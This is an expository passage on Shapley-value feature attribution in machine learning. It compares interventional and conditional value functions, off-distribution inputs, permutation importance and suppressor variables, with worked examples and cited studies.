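Each fact is easier to establish separately. When race is the first feature to become known, the conditional value changes by the average score for people of the applicant's race minus the average for everybody. An auditor can calculate that difference directly, without Shapley values. The Shapley value shrinks it by averaging in the orders where postcode comes first, after which race adds nothing if the model uses only postcode. In the duplicated-feature example, the direct comparison gives 1/2 and the conditional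 attribution only 1/4. To find which inputs produce the disparity, the auditor can randomise inputs and measure the change in the gap between groups, as Datta and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations can also identify proxies.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, instead searches for proxies by training a second classifier to predict a protected attribute, such as sex, from the Shapley values of the features the model uses. If the second classifier does better than chance, he concludes that the model treats the groups differently, even when their approval rates are equal. This avoids giving credit to an unused feature, but the test is strict. A lender that scored applicants on income alone would fail it wherever men and women have different incomes.

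### Which features to include

Once unused features can get credit, someone has to decide which of them to include. The lender's files may hold hundreds of columns that the score ignores. Intervening gives all of them zero credit, so including them changes nothing, but conditioning can shift some of income's credit to each column correlated with it.

Kumar and colleagues show that even an exact copy of a feature changes the result. Let $B$ be a feature, $C$ a copy of it, and $A$ some other feature, and write $\Delta(A, S)$ for what $A$ adds to the set $S$. With only $A$ and $B$ as players,

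$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(A, \varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(A, \{B\}).$$

With the copy included, $A$ comes before both $B$ and $C$ in only a third of the orders, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(A, \varnothing) + \tfrac{2}{3}\Delta(A, \{B\}).$$

In the example of the moving company that hires only men who are good lifters, suppose half the applicants are men and half of each sex are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1 and the average is 1/4, so gender and lifting split the difference of 3/4 and get 3/8 each. If the files list lifting ability twice, gender's share rises to 5/12, and the two lifting columns get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. Gender now appears more important than lifting, although the model and the applicant are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could therefore produce different numbers.

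The same issue explains Sundararajan and Najmi's further complaint that conditioning violates linearity. Linearity holds as long as the list of features stays the same, but their example changes the list. They consider the models $y^2$ and $x$ and their sum, at a rare input where $x$ and $y$ are both 5. They treat each separate model as having one feature and the sum as having two, so $y$ gets 22.5 for $y^2$ and nothing for $x$, but 13.25 for the sum. If both features are players in all three models, $y$ gets 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, which add up to 13.25.

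### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither value function is right in general. Intervening is "true to the model" because it describes what a particular model does with its inputs, while conditioning is "true to the data" because it reflects how the features are related in the world. They illustrate each with an experiment.

Chen and colleagues trained a model on Lending Club data to predict loan default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from interventional values than when it came from conditional ones. They conclude that interventional values are more useful to applicants who want to know what to change.

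This result follows partly from the choice of model. The experiment used a logistic regression and measured the log odds of default, in which that model is linear. In such a model, a feature's interventional attribution is exactly the change that results from setting the feature to its average. The experiment also changed only the model's inputs, not applicants' actual circumstances. It does confirm that conditional values can lead applicants to try to change features that have little or no effect on the score.

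The other experiment is from biology, where the model is only a means of studying genes. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking had more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking up to each position in the list.

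The reason is that lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. Intervening gives a dropped gene zero credit even if it helped cause the response. Conditioning spreads the credit over the group, so the dropped gene can be noticed, but genes that are merely correlated with it get credit too.

But Chen and colleagues found that changing the model worked about as well as changing the attribution, even in a case they chose to favour conditioning. They compared conditional values for the Lasso model with interventional values for an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. They also say that being true to the model is the better choice for most uses of explainable AI.

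### Does conditioning invent causes?

Rozenfeld rejects this division of labour, arguing that conditioning is unsound because it treats correlation as causation. Suppose there are two features. If $x_1$ affects $x_2$ in the world, a causal account would have $x_1$ join first and credit it with everything that follows from it, giving it an attribution of $v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)$, where $v$ is the conditional value function. If $x_2$ affects $x_1$ instead, $x_2$ should join first. The conditional Shapley value averages these two contradictory accounts, even when neither is true because a third factor drives both features.

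The algebra is correct, and it is a good reason not to read conditional attributions causally, but it doesn't rule out using them to measure information. A low barometer reading is evidence about the weather even though it doesn't affect the weather, and a conditional attribution can credit the reading for that. Gnasso takes this position. He accepts the causal argument for intervening but says that the two methods estimate different things. If the question is how the model works, though, Rozenfeld's conclusion still holds, because the information one feature carries about another is a fact about the data.

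Frye and colleagues supply the causal knowledge that conditioning lacks by using asymmetric Shapley values. They keep the conditional value function but drop the symmetry axiom, so they can average over only some orders. In one version, known causes must join before their effects. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, give a small example with genes $G$, disease stage $D$ and another factor $C$, such as age. Genes affect the stage of the disease, so $G$ must come before $D$, and only three of the six orders remain: $GDC$, $GCD$ and $CGD$. They apply the method to 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Genes often seem to add little to a prediction once a model knows the stage, possibly because the stage already reflects their effect.

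Frye and colleagues applied the same version to their census model by placing age, sex, native country and race before all other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours. They also describe a version that reverses the order to detect discrimination. In college admissions, for example, the choice of department would come before gender. Any credit left for gender then reflects influence that the choice of department doesn't explain.

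Asymmetric values depend heavily on the assumed causes. In the duplicated-feature example, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the attributions are 1/2 and 0, the same as with intervening. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are 0 and 1/2, so $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation.

Causal Shapley values, which Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, put the causal knowledge into the value function instead. Setting a feature also changes the features it affects. For instance, if people save half of any extra income, setting income higher raises savings, but setting savings higher doesn't change income. Someone has to supply the causal graph, as with other methods that use one.

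### Practice in 2026

Recent papers disagree about which version is standard. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, write that the interventional version has become dominant and that the most widely used open-source packages compute it. They add that SHAP's creators later adopted it for its causal interpretation. Gnasso says that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for decision trees, use the interventional version by default. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, say that conditional Shapley values have "become standard".

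The two claims probably refer to different things. Olsen and Christensen follow the 2017 definition of SHAP, which was conditional, and work on methods for estimating it. Whitehouse and colleagues describe what the common software calculates. Kumar and colleagues had already noted this mismatch in KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose algorithm, which has a conditional value function on paper but produces interventional estimates. Van de Wiel and colleagues use conditional values but call the interventional version more common.

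A method's label can mislead in other ways. TreeSHAP also has an option that estimates conditional averages from the number of training cases in each branch of a tree. Kumar and colleagues point out that this option still gives no credit to features the trees never use, because the trees hold no information about them. An auditor who used it to look for proxies would miss any attribute that the developers had removed from the model.

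Conditioning is becoming faster. Olsen and Christensen estimate the conditional averages with TabPFN, a network trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons and only slightly worse than the best in the others, and it ran in a fraction of the time. They tested only datasets with few enough features to evaluate every coalition. Strongly correlated features, for which the two definitions differ most, remain a problem. In Gnasso's simulations with a correlation of 0.9, his 95% confidence intervals contained the right conditional value only 73% of the time for one of the correlated features and 68% for the other.

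The choice also affects the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* showed eight kinds of Shapley explanation to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. In 3,735 case reviews, the participants decided whether each case was risky, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. They didn't choose between the kinds of explanation, so the study didn't measure direct preference.

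| Value function | Odds of a "clear" rating, relative to the average explanation | Odds of higher confidence, relative to no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, absent features drawn together | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Interventional, each absent feature drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 |

Of these three, only the version that draws each feature separately was significantly clearer than average, and only conditioning significantly raised confidence. None of the eight versions reliably made decisions more accurate. The researchers therefore warn that conditional explanations may encourage people to trust a model more than they should.

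They attribute the differences in ratings to the definitions rather than to errors in the calculation, but this is less certain for conditioning. They trained networks to approximate the Shapley values so that explanations could be produced quickly enough for working analysts. The network for conditional values identified the correct top feature in 63% of cases, compared with 80% or more for the two interventional versions. Some of the explanations that raised analysts' confidence therefore probably named the wrong feature.

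## Inputs that could not occur

An interventional value function fixes some features and draws the others independently of them, so it often runs the model on combinations of values that no real case has. Rozenfeld gives the example of age and having a driving licence. To explain a prediction about a 12-year-old, an analyst fixes the age at 12 and copies the licence entry from other people in the data, many of whom are adults who drive. The model then produces an output for a 12-year-old with a licence, an off-distribution input.

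Critics object that training never constrained the model's output on inputs that could not occur. Training fits a model to the cases in the data, so a bad output for a case that never occurs does not increase the training loss. Two models can therefore give the same output for every real person and still get very different attributions.

Suppose a model predicts how many thousand kilometres a person drives in a year. Half the people in the data are 12, have no licence and drive 0. The other half are 40, have a licence and drive 10. The average output is 5, so the attributions for a 12-year-old must add up to −5. Let $a$ be the model's output for a 12-year-old with a licence and $b$ its output for a 40-year-old without one. The interventional Shapley values are then $(a-b)/4 - 2.5$ for age and $(b-a)/4 - 2.5$ for the licence.

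| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Age | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the licence | 10 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Uses only age | 0 | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| Predicts driving only for 40-year-olds with a licence | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Extrapolates wildly | 30 | 0 | +5 | −10 |

All four models predict perfectly for everyone in the data. In the last model, being 12 appears to raise the predicted distance only because of its output for a person who doesn't exist.

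### Shuffling correlated features

The best-known experiments on this problem concern permutation importance, which scores a feature for a whole dataset instead of a single prediction. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, reruns the trained model and measures how much its error grows. Shuffling gives each case a value from the feature's overall distribution, so it breaks the links between features, as interventional attribution does.

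Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), simulated ten features between 0 and 1 and a target that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The first two features were either independent or had a correlation of 0.9. Since the first five have equal weights, one would expect them to tie. But when the first two were strongly correlated, shuffling ranked both of them higher in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in neural networks. Linear models don't have this problem. In a linear model, the expected importance of feature $j$ is

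$$2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient, $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value in case $i$ and $\bar x_j$ is its average. The formula contains no correlations, because a linear model continues along the same straight line wherever the inputs lie.

To find the cause, Hooker and colleagues used two correlated features and a target that depended only on the first. They plotted the average predictions of 100 random forests. Near the data, the predictions tracked the first feature. Away from the data, each tree predicted an average of distant cases. The trees selected those cases by splitting on either feature, so the second feature affected the predictions and gained importance. The predictions of 100 neural networks differed more from one another as the inputs moved away from the data, and this instability raised the apparent importance of features.

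The forests' predictions do depend on the second feature far from the data, so its score is correct in that sense. But the score is misleading about the target and about how the forests behave on the inputs they will normally receive.

### Hooker, Mentch and Zhou's remedies

Hooker and colleagues recommend four alternatives:

- Replace the feature's value with one drawn from its distribution given the other features, and keep the same model.
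- Drop the feature and train a new model.
- Shuffle the feature and train a new model on the shuffled data.
- Replace the value as in the first method, and train a new model on the result.

In simulations with ten datasets of 200 cases, all four methods ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation. They also lowered the scores of the first two features when these were correlated. For linear models, all four scores are roughly proportional to the feature's squared coefficient times the part of its variation that the other features can't predict.

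The choice of method can matter on real data. Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it, but quite unimportant when they also retrained the forest. An analyst selecting features by shuffling might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

The three methods that train a new model avoid extrapolation, but they measure whether a model could do without the feature. This is useful for choosing features but doesn't show how the original model uses them. The scores can also mislead when two features carry the same information, because each looks dispensable while the other is present. Hooker and colleagues suggest also removing such features in pairs.

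Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation 50 times with 2,000 cases each. They took the conditional score as correct. For the first two features, this score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.9. Under unrestricted shuffling, the scores from the linear model and the neural network stayed close to their values for independent features, while those from the random forest rose. The network's scores were therefore too high by the conditional standard, but the correlation did not raise them further, although it had in the original experiment.

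To keep shuffled inputs realistic, Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a normally distributed scale. They then predict the feature to be shuffled from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add these back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal, a condition that real data may not meet.

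### A house with a tax attribution of 448

Borgonovo and colleagues also measured the effect on Shapley values, using a dataset of 506 records of house values around Boston. The average value is about $22,500. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, and it explained about 92% of the variance in held-out data.

For one house, worth 8.8, the model predicted 6.0, but the attribution to the property tax rate was 448. To calculate this attribution, the software combined the house's features with those of other houses, and the model predicted about −1,000 for one of these combinations. By completeness, the attributions must add up to about 6.0 − 22.5 = −16.5, so the other features' attributions must have totalled about −464.5. Across the dataset, the attributions to highway access went as low as about −400.

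Permutation importance had the same problem. The score for the share of land zoned for large plots fell from about 220 to 0.72 when Borgonovo and colleagues kept the shuffled inputs realistic. The problem was much smaller overall in the neural network and the random forest, although the network's score for highway access was about 300% higher without the restriction. The size of the problem therefore depends on how a model extrapolates, and accuracy on ordinary houses doesn't measure that.

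### Why realistic inputs aren't enough

An attribution method can avoid inputs that could not occur by using only the model's outputs on real cases, but then it cannot always satisfy both Sensitivity(b) and completeness. Sensitivity(b) requires zero credit for features the model does not use, and completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output.

Suppose again that two features are always equal in the data, both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the rest. Let one model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and another be $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, and let the input to explain be (1, 1). Suppose also that a method explains a model using only the data and that model's outputs on them.

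1. The two models give the same output in every real case, so the method must give them the same attributions.
2. Since $f$ doesn't use $x_2$, Sensitivity(b) gives $x_2$ zero credit. Since $g$ doesn't use $x_1$, it gives $x_1$ zero credit.
3. The attributions for $f$ and $g$ are the same, so both features get zero in both models.
4. The output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1/2. They add up to 0.

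The same contradiction arises with a single baseline of (0, 0), where the attributions should add up to 1. A method must therefore consult outputs outside the data or break one of the axioms:

| Method | Credit in $f = x_1$ | Credit in $g = x_2$ | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | 1/2 and 0 | 0 and 1/2 | Using only real cases |
| Conditional Shapley | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 | Sensitivity(b) |
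| Zero for both | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Completeness |

The last row shows what happens when an analyst draws one feature's value conditionally without changing the model. If $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, drawing $x_1$ conditional on $x_2$ returns the value already there. The model's output stays the same, so neither feature gets any importance. This also explains why the score in the ten-feature simulation fell to 0.033 when the correlation was 0.9.

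The proof requires that some combinations of feature values never occur. If every combination has some chance of occurring, two continuous models that agree on all possible data must agree everywhere, and the contradiction disappears. In practice, datasets are finite and a very rare combination has almost no influence on training, so the analyst faces much the same choice.

The conflict comes from a stronger form of implementation invariance. The usual axiom requires equal attributions for two models that agree on every input, but the method in the proof must also give equal attributions to two models that agree only on inputs that can occur. Christopher Frye and others defend the stronger requirement in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They altered a model so that sex had an interventional attribution of zero, while 98.5% of its predictions stayed the same. Conditional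 attributions were similar for both models. They argue that two models that treat real people the same way have the same gender bias, and that an explanation should show this. That is reasonable if the question is how outcomes differ between men and women, but not if the question is which model uses the sex column.

Training doesn't determine whether a model will resemble $f$ or $g$; that may depend on the random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can always be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features at once. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68%. Averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models reduced the rate of reversals to below 1%, but the averages are tied for interchangeable features and no longer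 describe the particular model that made the decision.

### Discarding unrealistic inputs

One compromise keeps the interventional draws but throws away the unrealistic ones. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* starts from a region $Z$ of realistic inputs. The analyst discards every interventional draw that falls outside $Z$ and averages the model's output over the rest:

$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}\{(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\}\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr)}.$$

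The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a combination inside $Z$ and 0 otherwise. The region $Z$ might contain all inputs whose probability density exceeds some threshold, or be the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9% of the data. In practice the analyst can train a classifier to tell real cases from artificial ones.

This value function is linear in the model, and its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output within $Z$. Outputs outside $Z$ have no effect. If two models differ by at most some amount everywhere in $Z$, their value functions also differ by at most that amount.

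Sensitivity(b), however, needs an extra condition. The paper proves that it holds if $Z$ is a box, made by choosing a range for each feature separately, and if every feature always falls within its range. The method then discards nothing, so its attributions are the interventional ones. For example, a box that covers all ages in the data and both licence entries also includes the 12-year-old with a licence.

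A weaker condition is also enough to give an unused feature zero, namely that its value never affects whether an input counts as realistic. Correlated features usually fail this condition too, since a person's shoe size affects which ages are plausible. In the example with two equal features, $Z$ contains only the neighbourhoods of (0, 0) and (1, 1). Fixing either feature at 1 leaves only cases in which the other is 1, so each gets 1/4, the same as with conditioning.

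The paper defends this loss by arguing that a zero for the extra feature would be misleading, because one can always construct another model that agrees with the original inside $Z$ and uses that feature outside it. This is again the stronger form of implementation invariance, which will persuade only those who already think that a model's behaviour on realistic inputs is all that matters.

A larger region $Z$ brings the attributions closer to the interventional ones but lets in more doubtful inputs. A very thin region, which is common when many features depend on one another, discards most of the draws.

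### Weighting outputs by density

Attributions that rely on off-distribution inputs can also be made misleading, because a developer can change a model's outputs there while barely changing its ordinary predictions. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, respond by giving such outputs little weight. They multiply the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the input that produced it:

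$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\, p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

The model's output for an impossible combination has no effect on the attributions, because the combination's density is zero. Yeh and colleagues prove that this joint-baseline value function is the only one that satisfies their list of axioms, which includes robustness to changes in regions of low density. But unlike the axioms for a model alone, theirs require a feature to get zero only if neither the output nor the density depends on it, and the attributions add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$ instead of the change in output.

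So the method explains the product of output and density. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* shows how far this can be from explaining the model. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and normally distributed, and let the model be $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$, which uses only $x_1$. Multiplying by the density gives

$$e^{x_1^2/2} \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

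The product depends only on $x_2$, so any credit goes to the feature the model ignores and none to the feature it uses. This happens even though the two features are independent, in which case conditional and interventional attributions agree and are both correct.

Yeh and colleagues tested robustness with two networks that predicted income from census data. The networks made the same prediction for over 99% of the test cases but treated sex differently on unrealistic inputs. From the first network to the second, the attribution to sex turned negative with ordinary baselines, fell by more than half with conditional values, and fell only slightly with density weighting. Conditioning was still affected because the known values can themselves be a rare combination, and the average then depends on outputs in a region with little data.

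In a test on photographs, the pixels with the largest attributions were removed first, and methods were scored by the area under the curve of the model's output, where a smaller area is better. Baseline Shapley scored 0.504, density weighting 0.549 and conditioning 0.556. When the curve tracked output times density instead, density weighting scored best with 0.207, against 0.27 and 0.348 for the other two. Baseline Shapley and density weighting each scored best on the quantity that the method divides among the features. Density weighting was more practical than conditioning, because its classifier took 74 seconds to train, while the network that estimated the conditional values took 2,976 seconds.

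*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* compares all four approaches on a model that returns the first of two features, which have a correlation of 0.85. The model doesn't use the second feature, so that feature should never get the larger attribution. Over 500 cases, it never did with interventional values, but it did in 4% of cases with the restricted version, about 20% with density weighting and more than 30% with conditioning. In a second test, the model also used the second feature, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. The second feature then got the larger attribution in more than half the cases with interventional values and in about 10% with the restricted version, the lowest share of the four approaches.

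These figures support the restricted version as a compromise, but not decisively. The second test counts credit for the extra feature as an error, even though the altered model does use that feature on some inputs.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, split each conditional attribution into a direct part, from setting the feature's value, and a dependent part, from what that value reveals about the features still unknown. In the model $f = x_1$ with two equal features, each feature's attribution is 1/4, which is entirely direct for $x_1$ and entirely dependent for $x_2$. The reader can then see that the model doesn't use $x_2$. But computing the direct part still requires model outputs for unrealistic inputs, and the direct parts alone don't add up to the change in output.

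### When strange outputs are worth knowing

Defenders of interventional attribution can reply that a strange output on a strange input is a fact about the model. If the Boston regression predicts −1,000 for some combination of taxes and roads, that is part of the model's behaviour, and an explanation of the model need not leave it out. Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical fault of the interventional approach, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and says it can often be at least partly remedied. More data may help with rare combinations but not with impossible ones, because nobody can collect records of 12-year-olds with driving licences or say how far they ought to drive.

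The reply is strong when the purpose is debugging. Unrealistic inputs reach models in use when, for example, a clerk mistypes an age, a sensor fails, or a lender starts accepting applicants unlike those in its files. An engineer who finds the prediction of −1,000 can simplify the regression or make the program reject such inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest plotting the model's predictions for real cases beside those for the shuffled ones. A long tail that appears only after shuffling is a sign of extrapolation.

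Michiels and colleagues accept that interventions create unrealistic inputs but argue that they still help auditors detect bias. Their example is a court program that predicts reoffending from past offences alone, which are correlated with race. Interventional attribution correctly gives race no credit. If race did get credit, an auditor would still need to check which inputs were responsible. If changing race changes the output for combinations of features that real defendants have, that is evidence that the program's use of race affects people. If the output changes only for combinations that nobody has, the program uses race, but no current defendant's score depends on it.

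The reply is weakest for an ordinary decision about a realistic case. Suppose the owner of the house valued at 6.0 wants to know why the model didn't give a higher figure. An attribution of 448 to property tax is a correct average over the comparisons the software made, but some of those comparisons involve houses that could not exist. Even as a description of the program, it would be of little use to the owner, because it mixes the model's response to plausible tax rates with its failures on inputs far from the data. An analyst here has good reason to restrict the inputs and accept that an unused feature may then get some credit.

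Chen and colleagues, who prefer interventional values for explaining a model, also see unrealistic inputs as a drawback. They suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, so that changing one factor could not create an impossible case. Interventional and conditional values would then agree. In the driving example, age and licence might become age and "has a licence, if old enough". An analyst would have to find such factors for every model, and the factors would have to make sense to the person reading the explanation.

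## Features that help a model but are unrelated to the target

Even on realistic inputs, an accurate model may rely on a feature that is unrelated to the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) base a broad criticism of feature attribution on such features in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They argue that people who see a feature marked as important assume it is related to the target, and that most popular methods don't justify this assumption.

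### Suppressor variables

Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a reading that is ordinary at 70 may be a warning sign at 30. A model that also receives the patient's age can subtract the usual reading for that age and use the difference. Age improves the predictions, even though old and young patients get the disease equally often.

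In this example from Haufe and colleagues, age is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that still improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) cite work on suppressors from as early as 1941 and note that the definitions partly contradict one another. Their definition is wider and includes some features that are related to the target. In photographs, lighting or weather can be a suppressor.

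A suppressor is unrelated to the target, but using it can make a model more accurate. By contrast, in a well-known case of a faulty image classifier, a watermark appeared more often in some classes than in others. The watermark was therefore related to the target in the training data, and a model that relied on it could fail on other pictures.

In the blood pressure model, a higher age lowers the predicted risk for a given reading. An older patient's age therefore gets a negative attribution, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that age protects against the disease.

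### A model that removes noise exactly

Haufe and colleagues also give a simpler example. Let $X_2$ be independent of the target $Y$, and let

$$X_1 = Y - X_2.$$

Adding $X_2$ to $X_1$ recovers $Y$ exactly, so the best model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$. For example, if $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, then $X_1 = -1$, and the model correctly outputs $-1 + 2 = 1$.

Let all the averages be zero. Since both coefficients are 1, the interventional attributions equal the feature values, −1 for $X_1$ and +2 for $X_2$. These add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires. But $X_1$, the only feature that is informative by itself, seems to count against the correct answer, while $X_2$, which is unrelated to the target, gets twice the output.

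In the world, changing $X_2$ also changes $X_1$. If $X_2$ rises from 2 to 3 while $Y$ stays at 1, $X_1$ falls from −1 to −2 and the output is still 1. If an analyst instead enters 3 for $X_2$ and leaves $X_1$ at −1, the output rises to 2. Interventional attribution measures the effect of this edit to the input, as it did for the applicant's income. Haufe and colleagues emphasise that the output does not respond to real changes in $X_2$, and question what it means to say such a model "uses" the feature.

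If $Y$ can take the value 2, then −1 and 3 are the feature values of an ordinary case, so restricting the method to realistic inputs would not remove the credit for $X_2$.

### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. Haufe and colleagues state this as the statistical association property:

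$$\phi_j \neq 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are statistically dependent.}$$

The requirement is one-way, so a feature related to the target may still get zero attribution, because a model need not use it. Sensitivity(b) has the same form but concerns the model, allowing a non-zero attribution only if the model's function depends on the feature.

The statistical association property conflicts with Sensitivity(a). In the example above, the input (−1, 2) and the baseline (−1, 0) differ only in $X_2$, and the output changes from −1 to 1. Sensitivity(a) therefore requires a non-zero attribution for $X_2$, while the statistical association property requires an attribution of zero, so no method can satisfy both.

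The property can also exclude features that help predict the target. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Either feature alone gives no information about the target, but together they determine it, so the property requires zero attribution for both. Martin and Haufe use a product of two features to argue that it isn't enough to judge features one at a time. They print the example with values of 0 and 1, for which each feature is informative alone, but it works with −1 and 1. Wilming, Budding and colleagues likewise accept that the information about an image's class may lie entirely in relations between pixels.

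### Which methods give credit to suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the attributions of many methods for a slightly more general case. The target is −1 or 1 with equal probability. $X_1$ is the target plus noise, and $X_2$ is only noise. The two noise terms are normally distributed, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier is linear, with weights

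$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The suppressor's weight is non-zero whenever the noise terms are correlated, and most methods pass this on to the attribution.

| Credit for the suppressor when $c \neq 0$ | Methods |
|---|---|
| Non-zero | Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, standard LRP, interventional and conditional Shapley values, permutation importance, partial dependence plots, counterfactual explanations |
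| Zero | Pattern, FIRM, M-plots, Shapley shares of explained variance from a single model |

The methods in the second row use how features relate to the target or to the model's output in real cases. Pattern, for example, is the covariance between a feature and the output. M-plots show the average output among cases that share a feature's value, and FIRM measures how much that average varies. In the example with $X_1 = Y - X_2$, all three give $X_2$ zero because the output always equals $Y$, which is unrelated to $X_2$. Shapley shares of explained variance lose this property if the analyst trains a new model for each set of features.

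Looking only at the highest-ranked features doesn't necessarily help. In an example from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues with $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, the suppressor's weight is 0.90, more than twice that of the informative feature. But weights depend on the features' units, whereas interventional attributions also reflect how far each value is from its average. In this example, the suppressor's attributions have a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 0.62 for the informative feature. The suppressor's attributions always vary less than the informative feature's in this family of models, although they can be larger for an individual case, as the +2 and −1 were.

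To study the problem, Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, and every pixel had additional noise. A classifier can use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left, which makes the upper-right pixels suppressors.

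They trained linear classifiers at five signal strengths and scored each method by how well it ranked class-related pixels above the others. This score, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a chance ranking and 1 for a perfect one. At the highest signal strength the classifiers were almost perfect, but LIME and the permutation methods levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two versions of Pattern for neural networks came close to 1.

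The winning methods had an advantage because they measure almost the same thing as the test, namely which pixels vary with the class. They also reveal less about individual predictions. The two neural versions produced maps that barely resembled the image being explained and closely matched their average map over all images. Pattern also violates Sensitivity(b). In the lender's files, shoe size varies with income and therefore with the score, so Pattern would give it credit even though the formula doesn't use it.

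Wilming, Budding and colleagues don't claim that their figures hold generally, and say the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate. Later work extends the problem to non-linear models. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) uses smoothed background noise, which creates suppressors by correlating pixels outside an object with pixels on it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to such models, and Haufe and colleagues report that the new method improves results on non-linear benchmarks.

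### Why conditioning doesn't solve the problem

Conditional Shapley values do not give suppressors zero attribution, even though they take correlations into account. The image benchmark used the SHAP setting that allows for correlated features.

The example with $X_1 = Y - X_2$ shows why. Let $Y$ and $X_2$ be normally distributed with equal variance. Knowing only that $X_2 = 2$ leaves the expected output at 0, because $X_2$ is unrelated to $Y$. Knowing only that $X_1 = -1$ lowers the expected output to −1/2, because half of the variance in $X_1$ comes from $Y$.

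| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ only | −1 | −1/2 |
| $X_2$ only | 2 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

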